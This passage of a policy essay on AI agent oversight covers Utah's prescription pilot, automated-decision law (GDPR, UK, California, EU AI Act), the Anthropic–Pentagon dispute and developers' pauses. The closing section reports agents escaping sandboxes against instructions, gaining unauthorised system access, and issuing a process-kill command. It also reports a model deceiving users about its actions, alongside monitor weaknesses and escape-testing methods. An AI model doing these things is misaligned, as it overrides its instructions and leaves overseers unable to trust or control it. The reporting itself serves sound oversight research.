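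Utah published results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

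Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give its size. At the reported rates, the agent would recommend about 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests, and the first doctor would question about 65 of them. A second doctor reviewed the questioned cases and usually thought the extra information unnecessary. At least one of the two doctors accepted 97% of the recommended renewals, which would leave about 22 of the 720 that neither accepted.

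The 97% figure is biased in the agent's favor because the second doctor reviewed only the objections. A second review of the 655 renewals that the first doctor accepted might have produced new objections. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, offers a fairer comparison. It reports that reviewers agree with the agent as often as with each other, which is encouraging, although reviewers who agree can still be wrong.

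The agent and the doctors could also make the same mistake, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new medicine and the agent does not ask the right follow-up question, both may approve a dangerous combination, and the trial would record this as agreement.

Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, though the state has begun an independent evaluation. The card industry does not let assessors judge a control they helped design, and a similar rule here would make the results more convincing. Still, the disagreements do not appear to have been dangerous. In its update after about three months, the Office said that Doctronic had rated them between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

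Doctronic's best-known figure is weaker evidence. The company says its system matched doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time, but this figure measures agreement on treatment plans in 500 urgent-care appointments. The system and the doctor agreed on the leading diagnosis in 81% of those appointments. Renewing a medicine for a chronic illness is a different task because it depends on what has changed since the last visit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that company scientists wrote the paper presenting these results and that nobody had independently reviewed it.

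An outside security test that deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses. The Office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit harm to "typical users" and that "hard stops" prevent the agent from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. The assurance about typical users does not cover people who set out to deceive the agent. The hard stops are more useful against such people, provided that a structural limit enforces them.

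Doctronic could use the results to make the agent less cautious. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would help patients whom the agent would otherwise refer unnecessarily, but Doctronic should then restart its count of clean reviews. The Office says it is not rushing to make the agent less cautious.

The results also don't show much benefit yet. The Office says it lacks robust evidence because it planned to measure most benefits in later phases. While a doctor checks everything, the trial cannot show how much work the agent would save if doctors checked less. Utah can learn that only by reducing the review, so it needs good evidence from the first phase.

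### Doctors' objections and the replies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the trial immediately. Board members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the demand for immediate suspension the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the trial before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also said Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in each phase before the next begins, which is a firmer commitment than a simple count of patients. The reply answers the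 demand well, but it does not settle whether the later phases would be safe, and the officials did not define consistent safety.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal-medicine doctors, focused on those later phases and argued in June that agreement between the agent and reviewing doctors is not enough to show that the agent is safe. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the agent misses important problems or treats some groups of patients worse than others. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected to treating renewals as low-risk administrative work.

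Pavelle supports the trial because patients are also harmed when they don't get their medicine. He attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking medicines as prescribed, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. Refusing every renewal would therefore not be safe either, although these figures don't show how many deaths automated renewals would prevent, since he includes patients who cannot afford the medicine.

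The Office also compares the agent with current practice, in which clinicians sometimes approve renewals in batches with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills based on dispensing records. It accepts that these comparisons have limits, because a pharmacist may know the patient, and missing information matters most in chronic illness.

For that reason the Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical records or arrange a video appointment. It decided against a strict requirement, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of the two, and that the company record the reason when a patient declines. This keeps the service open to people without a regular doctor, but their records are the most likely to be incomplete.

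Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-policy professor who also advises the state on healthcare AI, raised two further concerns in *JAMA Health Forum*, according to TechTarget. She found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted system without the scrutiny it first received. This is a practical concern because Pavelle hopes to include injectables and has suggested moving beyond renewals to medicines for conditions such as strep throat, as Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported in March. Success with blood-pressure renewals would be poor evidence that the system could handle either expansion safely.

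### Different conditions for different drugs

After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the Office issued a memorandum in May proposing new conditions for some of the riskier drugs on the list. This moved the trial closer to a class-by-class approach.

| Drugs | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs | Remove them from the list |
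| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots | Ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting medicines and medical procedures before each renewal, and refer any "yes" to a doctor; limit the first supply to 30 days; require a doctor's visit at about 90 days and then twice-yearly reviews; keep current laboratory results on file |
| Steroids such as prednisone | Bar automated renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, require a doctor's visit at 60 days and then every quarter |
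| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days |

These conditions fit the harm better than a single count of 250. They also weaken the Office's argument, in the same memorandum, that the list already excluded the drugs for which medical records matter most. If chlorthalidone needs a recent blood test, it is hard to see why it was on a list that excluded drugs needing laboratory monitoring. The proposal does not name ticagrelor, which Doctronic's list puts in the same class as the three clot-preventing drugs.

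The state has since shortened the list, but reports differ on how many drugs it removed. Its slides mention one, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July that the state had removed "several", including one for irregular heartbeats. The slides also mention clearer procedures for certain drugs, but do not confirm that every condition in the table took effect.

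### Utah's newer trials

Utah announced three more healthcare trials in October 2026. In one of them, Nolla Health's agent chooses a first treatment for acne, so it has more to decide than Doctronic's agent, which repeats a doctor's earlier choice. But it can prescribe only eight creams and other topical medicines, and their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month. If each patient has one prescription, finding no errors in the first 100 reviews would put an upper limit of 3% on the error rate. That is easier to accept for an acne cream than 1.2% is for a blood thinner.

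August AI's trial is closer to Doctronic's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes renewals of non-controlled medicines for stable adults, with checks for drug interactions and suicide risk. HealthDay reports that August AI needs regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight, so reaching a set number of patients is not enough.

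The state also changed how it involves doctors. Nolla met with the licensing board before the state approved its trial, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

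## Decisions that law and policy reserve to people

Utah kept controlled substances out of its prescription trial because patients can abuse them. Stronger safeguards might one day resolve that concern about risk. But lawmakers sometimes reserve a decision to people because they think a person ought to make it, however rarely a machine would get it wrong.

Lawmakers might bar an AI agent from deciding whom to dismiss because nobody can put a limit on the harm from its errors, or because an employee deserves a hearing from a person who will answer for the decision. Evidence that the agent makes fewer mistakes than an employer's managers is a reason to relax a ban based on the first concern, but it does not address the second. Many laws combine the two reasons without making this explicit, so it is hard to predict whether better evidence will ever lead lawmakers to lift a ban.

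### The default bar in Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

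In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions that must all hold for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Article 22 covers an agent that rejects job applicants by itself, but not one that files a company's invoices, because that agent decides nothing important about anyone.

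Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. An organisation must therefore find an exception before it lets the system decide. There are three:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

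An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a national law, that law must guarantee the same rights and require sound statistical methods, as well as measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

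None of the three exceptions depends on accuracy. A lender cannot avoid the bar by proving that its software makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers, which suggests that the bar is not only about risk. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a practitioner's commentary, links the rule to human dignity and to protecting people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". The safeguards have more to do with risk, since the CJEU explains them by the danger of errors and discrimination. The consent exception complicates the appeal to dignity, because it lets people give up the protection.

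### When a score is already the decision

The CJEU's judgment largely stops organisations from getting around the bar by having an employee sign off whatever the software recommends. That workaround can seem easy because *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes automated processing as processing "without human intervention".

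The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

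The CJEU disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". Since the score played a determining role, the CJEU held that producing it was itself an automated decision under Article 22, even though the bank formally took the last step.

The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its reasoning to OQ, and the bank could not explain the score because it would not generally know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Any organisation could then avoid Article 22 by splitting an automated decision into a score and a final step that merely applies it.

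The same reasoning should apply to many approval gates. Suppose an agent ranks job applicants, and a recruiter rejects everyone below a certain rank without reading their applications. The recruiter adds nothing to the ranking, so a court would probably treat the ranking as the decision. The judgment involved two organisations, but it would be odd if a company could avoid the ban by doing both steps itself.

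The CJEU gives no percentage for how heavily a person must rely on a score before the score becomes the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A high refusal rate alone does not show whether the score decided the outcome. If a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores, its loan officers may have deferred to the score, or they may have examined each file and reached the same conclusion. The bank could find out by hiding the score from the officers in a sample of cases. If they then approved many of the low scorers, the score had probably been deciding the outcome.

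The judgment allowed SCHUFA to continue credit scoring if one of the exceptions applied, and the German court had to determine whether national law supplied one, as the law firm Michalsons explains. The court had already expressed serious doubts that national law did so, because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

### Britain's move towards permission

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU. The article allowed significant, solely automated decisions only under an exception, according to *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D in the UK's version of the GDPR, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes, while the original remains in force in the EU.

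Under the new articles, an organisation may generally let software make significant decisions if it provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old approach now applies mainly to sensitive data, for which the organisation still needs explicit consent or another specific justification.

In the terms used for agents, Parliament replaced a default exclusion with compensating controls. This changes little in practice for a lender that relied on the contract exception, because it already had to offer human intervention. It changes more for an organisation that could not show that automation was necessary for a contract and had neither consent nor a law to rely on.

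The British safeguards mostly help people who use them. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 200 applicants and ten of them ask for a human review. Even if the reviewer corrects all ten decisions, 190 wrong refusals stand. The EU's contract exception has the same weakness. But Britain now allows more decisions to depend on such safeguards, so it matters more there whether people know they can complain and whether a late correction can undo the harm.

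An organisation cannot avoid the British rules by adding a token reviewer either. Article 22A classes a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and the organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act also allows ministers to specify in regulations what counts as meaningful, so the definition could change without a new Act.

### California's ban on dismissal by software alone

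California's law is narrower than the EU's. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text, reproduced in *SB 947* (2026) on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Such a system is software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement, so an AI agent that reviews employees' performance would normally qualify.

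An employer may still rely primarily on the system if a person corroborates the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations, work samples and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

Whether the review works can depend on which evidence the reviewer checks. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of an AI tool that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absenteeism. A reviewer who opens the employee's file finds that the employee was on legally protected leave. But the law also accepts corroboration from the data behind the output, so another reviewer might check only the timecards, see the absences, and confirm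 the tool's mistake. This would be a common-cause failure, since the tool and the reviewer would both have relied on the timecards. To guard against this, an employer should require at least one source that the system did not use.

The boundary between "solely" and "primarily" is also unclear. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* made this point about an earlier bill that used the same words, and SB 947 does not define either one. The corroboration duty reduces the problem, because a manager who signs without checking anything breaks the law whichever word applies.

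Employees must receive a separate written notice when their employer primarily relied on such a system. The notice must state that a person corroborated the output and name a contact who can give more information. Employees may also ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

Once someone proves that an employer used a system for the decision, the employer must show that it either complied or did not primarily rely on the system. The opening of that clause mentions "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions but not dismissals, so an employer might argue that it does not carry the burden of proof in a dismissal case.

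The penalty is $500 per violation. If an employer dismissed 40 people without corroboration and each dismissal counted as one violation, it would owe

40 × $500 = $20,000

That might cost less than reviewing the cases properly. But the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also sue for punitive damages and legal fees, which could make a violation far more expensive.

SB 947 leaves out many decisions that affect workers. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025. That bill covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and protected independent contractors as well as employees, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom agreed that unregulated automation could harm workers but objected to notification duties for "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation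 Of AI In Employment Decisions*). SB 947 also exempts some federal defence and aviation work, and workers whose union agreement explicitly waives it and protects them in other ways.

The bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, appealed to both reasons for reserving a decision to people. His office quotes him warning that workers lack safeguards against harm and insisting that "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans". The ban has no exception for accurate systems, so even an employer with flawless software would need a person to corroborate each dismissal that relied primarily on it.

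The differences between the three laws are easiest to see in a single case. Suppose an agent recommends dismissing an employee for poor attendance.

| What the manager does | EU | UK | California, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the agent dismisses the employee itself | Barred unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards, with stricter conditions if the agent uses health data | Barred |
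| Signs without checking | Probably barred unless an exception applies, if the recommendation determines the outcome | Same rules as if the agent had acted alone | Barred |
| Checks the personnel file and is free to disagree | Probably outside Article 22 | Probably outside the rules on solely automated decisions | Allowed, with a notice if the employer relied primarily on the agent |

### Controls and outright bans in the EU's AI Act

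The EU's AI Act bans certain practices altogether and permits what it calls high-risk systems under controls. The high-risk category includes AI used to recruit or dismiss workers or to assess people's creditworthiness, so a credit-scoring system like SCHUFA's can fall under both the AI Act and the GDPR.

Article 9(5) requires the provider of a high-risk system to first use design to eliminate or reduce the risks it has identified, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, the provider must add suitable mitigation and control measures. It must also give the organisations that use the system the information they need and, where appropriate, training. This order resembles the hierarchy of controls in occupational safety.

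After these steps, the provider must be able to judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The requirement for each hazard works as a non-compensatory rule, meaning that strengths elsewhere cannot offset an unacceptable risk. A recruitment tool that saves time and usually chooses well would still fail if it left an unacceptable risk of discriminating against disabled applicants.

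The Act sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable" and no rule for cases where nobody can estimate the residual risk, but its wording suggests excluding the functions or uses that create such a risk. A provider that cannot estimate a risk will struggle to justify judging it acceptable, and without that judgement it has not met the requirement. It could remove the function that creates the risk, or limit the system's use until it can make the judgement.

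Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a short list of practices, including social scoring that leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or unrelated to the context the data came from, building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, and inferring emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. A company cannot make emotion recognition in job interviews lawful by adding human review or showing that the system is accurate.

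Some of the bans in Article 5 depend on harm or on the part people play in a decision. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Another ban covers predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that someone will commit a crime, but it allows AI to support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places also has exceptions, such as searching for a missing person. Article 5 therefore permits some uses of these technologies, but it sets the limits in law, so a company cannot change them through its own risk assessment.

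The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 9, were due to follow in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) also reports that new bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026. Until the high-risk requirements apply, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the more immediate limit on an agent that scores loan applicants in the EU.

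### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment is political and isn't backed by a treaty, inspections or penalties.

Both reasons for reserving decisions to people apply especially strongly to nuclear weapons. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people and provoke retaliation, so nobody could cap the harm at a tolerable level. Testing couldn't show that the failure rate is low enough, because a simulated crisis may differ from a real one in ways that matter. Even if a machine never made a technical error, many people would still think that only an accountable human should decide to use these weapons.

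The statement does not specify how far AI may influence that person. If an AI system reports an incoming attack and a president has only minutes to respond, the president may have little basis for doubting the report. The president would formally make the decision, but it could depend almost entirely on the AI system's output, much as the bank's refusal depended on SCHUFA's score. Keeping a person in charge of the launch order therefore protects less than it appears to, unless that person also has time and independent evidence.

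### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments have not made a comparable commitment on all conventional weapons. US defence policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2026 the US defence department fell out with Anthropic, whose Claude models it used, over whether a supplier could impose its own limit.

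The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. These details come from the company's later court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

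Anthropic gives different reasons for its two limits. In a public statement in February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might eventually prove important for national defence. Better evidence of reliability could therefore remove this objection. He opposed mass domestic surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, and making models more accurate would not resolve that objection.

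The department wanted the law, rather than a supplier's policy, to set the limits. When Anthropic refused, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes in March 2026. The department ordered Anthropic's products off its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts ruled in opposite ways.

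In California, a federal judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found that it did not apply to a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. The judge also found that the department had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the ruling called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

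On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this second statute covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, even without a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

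The department's strongest practical argument is that a model might refuse a task in the middle of an operation, and the majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear this. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges cited earlier refusals by the model, although Anthropic had since resolved them. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but the court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

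The department excluded Claude completely rather than examining its uses one by one and keeping those that Anthropic's limits could not affect. The court accepted that the department need not bear the delay, expense and uncertainty of a detailed review. An organisation may reasonably make the same choice about an agent whose risks it cannot bound. However, excluding a supplier across all defence work also burdens contractors who had no part in the dispute.

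Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only subversive or deceptive conduct, as the words around it do, and warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked. Seventeen former national security officials argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that the ruling would discourage AI developers from adopting safeguards, and that the Pentagon had announced its decision before completing the review that the statute requires, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

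Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless the ruling changes, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

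## AI developers that withdrew and restored their own agents' access

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew access from their own models after agents took actions that the companies' tests had not led them to expect. The Pentagon, by contrast, excluded a model built by an outside company. Utah planned from the start to expand its prescription agent's authority in stages, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had already judged the risk acceptable and, after discovering their mistake, had to decide what evidence would justify restoring access.

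| Case | Trigger | What the developer withdrew | What stayed allowed | Condition for return | Who judged it met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, before July | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed | Employees' use of the model | Further training and testing | New monitoring, and a replay of past failures | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's research computers, July–August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a coming model had dangerous hacking ability | Some code execution and tool use; two weeks of training on models meant for release; the largest planned training run | Smaller training runs and tests; work that met the new rules | Stronger isolation and monitoring for each piece of work | OpenAI |
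| Anthropic's tests and training, August | Claude models' unauthorised access to real systems during tests | Cyber-security tests of unreleased models; higher-risk training environments | Customers' use of safeguarded models; lower-risk training | New automatic blocks, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers; manual review of some training environments | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's most capable models, 20 September–1 October | A research model's access to the internet | Training, evaluation and use with tools | Security tests by agents; work with less capable models | Repairs after those tests, and no live internet in training | OpenAI |
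| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | More deception and overstepping than its predecessor | The planned public release | Further training from the same base model | None, because OpenAI plans later models instead | No return |

Whenever access returned, the company that wanted it back had decided that it was safe.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a mathematical conjecture, and a limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring when OpenAI saw behaviour that its tests had missed. In one case, the model had instructions to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the rules of the public contest it was working on called for a submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model got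 out of its sandbox and followed the contest rules.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the technique and used it in their own entries.

Tests designed for earlier models, which usually stopped when they met an obstacle, understated what a more persistent model would do. OpenAI's controls also checked actions one at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable steps that led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal access and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, after which the user decides whether to let the model continue. This approval gate depends on the user taking the alarm seriously despite wanting the task finished.

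Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI does not give the number of replays or the share caught, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The replays also covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about, as did its test of Operator's monitor.

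The severity ratings are debatable too. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, but it timed out before it could run. If OpenAI rated the action by what happened, the lucky timeout lowered its severity rating. The rating may still have been right if the machine held nothing important.

OpenAI restored only limited access, which this evidence supports better than it would have supported full access. By 20 July, several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

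### Returning access one workload at a time

OpenAI withdrew access more broadly after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might have internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code. It then examined each workload, such as a training run or a set of tests, to decide whether the workload could resume.

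OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, so it may practise with tools long before any customer uses it. OpenAI kept the largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

OpenAI was also cautious because it had determined on 7 August that its coming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during development at that level, even if the company does not plan to release the model. OpenAI therefore applied its strictest security rules to Astra, and many workloads were still on hold on 18 August. It moved safety research into the new environments first, which was sensible because it needed that research to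 judge whether other work could resume.

OpenAI's new monitoring system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The agent could therefore keep working for up to an hour after detection, whereas the agent that deleted PocketOS's data needed only nine seconds. Monitoring on this timescale can cut short a long intrusion, but only a structural limit can stop a fast, irreversible action.

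### Anthropic's partial return

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber-security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had run the models without their usual cyber safeguards to measure what they could do. An outside organisation's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident in its own testing, in which it had intentionally given the model internet access.

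Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its risk estimate depended on that environment being sealed, and when it was not, few other safeguards were in place. The company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests.

It resumed its internal tests after adding a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes. Outside testers had to commit to a set of practices, including:

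- They give the model no internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation.
- They state in the prompt which targets and actions are permitted.
- They monitor each run continuously and end it if the model goes beyond those limits.
- They check that the task is possible, because agents facing an impossible task often look for another way to complete it.

The last practice reduces risk without changing the agent's permissions. The limits stated in the prompt are only instructions, so they are useful mainly as an addition to the isolation. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic and the tester must determine whether they can "reliably detect and halt" a run that leaves its scope, but Anthropic does not specify an acceptable failure rate.

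Anthropic restored training more slowly. It had paused higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. By 31 August, it had resumed most reinforcement learning with a similar classifier. Some high-risk environments remained closed until a person could review them, and others until Anthropic deployed a better classifier. These conditions fit the risk more closely than a single restart date for all training.

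But manual reviewers can wrongly dismiss warnings. In April, months before it disclosed the incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

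In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's pause, although Anthropic also stopped some of its own training. Each company applied its own standard to its own models, so an outsider could not tell whether OpenAI was too cautious or Anthropic too lenient.

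### The September pause

On 20 September, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the error to 2 September. This is probably a mistake, because The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

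OpenAI needed some capable agents to test the repairs, so it could not withdraw them all. It had teams of these agents try to escape from its research environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

OpenAI did not restore all of its models' access. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access, in what *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls "an offline world". OpenAI bases this restriction on the current state of alignment research (work on making models behave as people intend), monitoring and internet security, so it could lift the restriction if those improve.

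In the statement that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI says that in the tests it found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. There might still be difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would notice, so the conclusion depends partly on how good the monitors are.

Three weeks after training resumed, two nonprofit safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, one of which could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. They had studied the system as it was on or before 21 July, so their findings do not show that it was still faulty in October. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

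### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was more deceptive about which actions it had taken. She said it also did worse on "scope authorization", meaning that it went ahead without asking and sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

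Both faults weaken the controls around an agent. A confirmation step that relies on the model fails when the model does not request confirmation, and a user given a false account of the model's work may not know that anything needs undoing. Structural limits and independent logs would still help, but OpenAI would have had to rely on them more than with the older model.

OpenAI treated its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra as separate from the training pause. It was still withholding the model on 18 November, but it hopes to build later GPT-6 models by training the same base model further. The decision shows that comparing a new model with its predecessor can reveal a regression even when nobody can say what absolute failure rate is tolerable. OpenAI has not always withheld a model because of a regression. In 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, although that agent refused fewer high-stakes financial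 tasks than Operator had.

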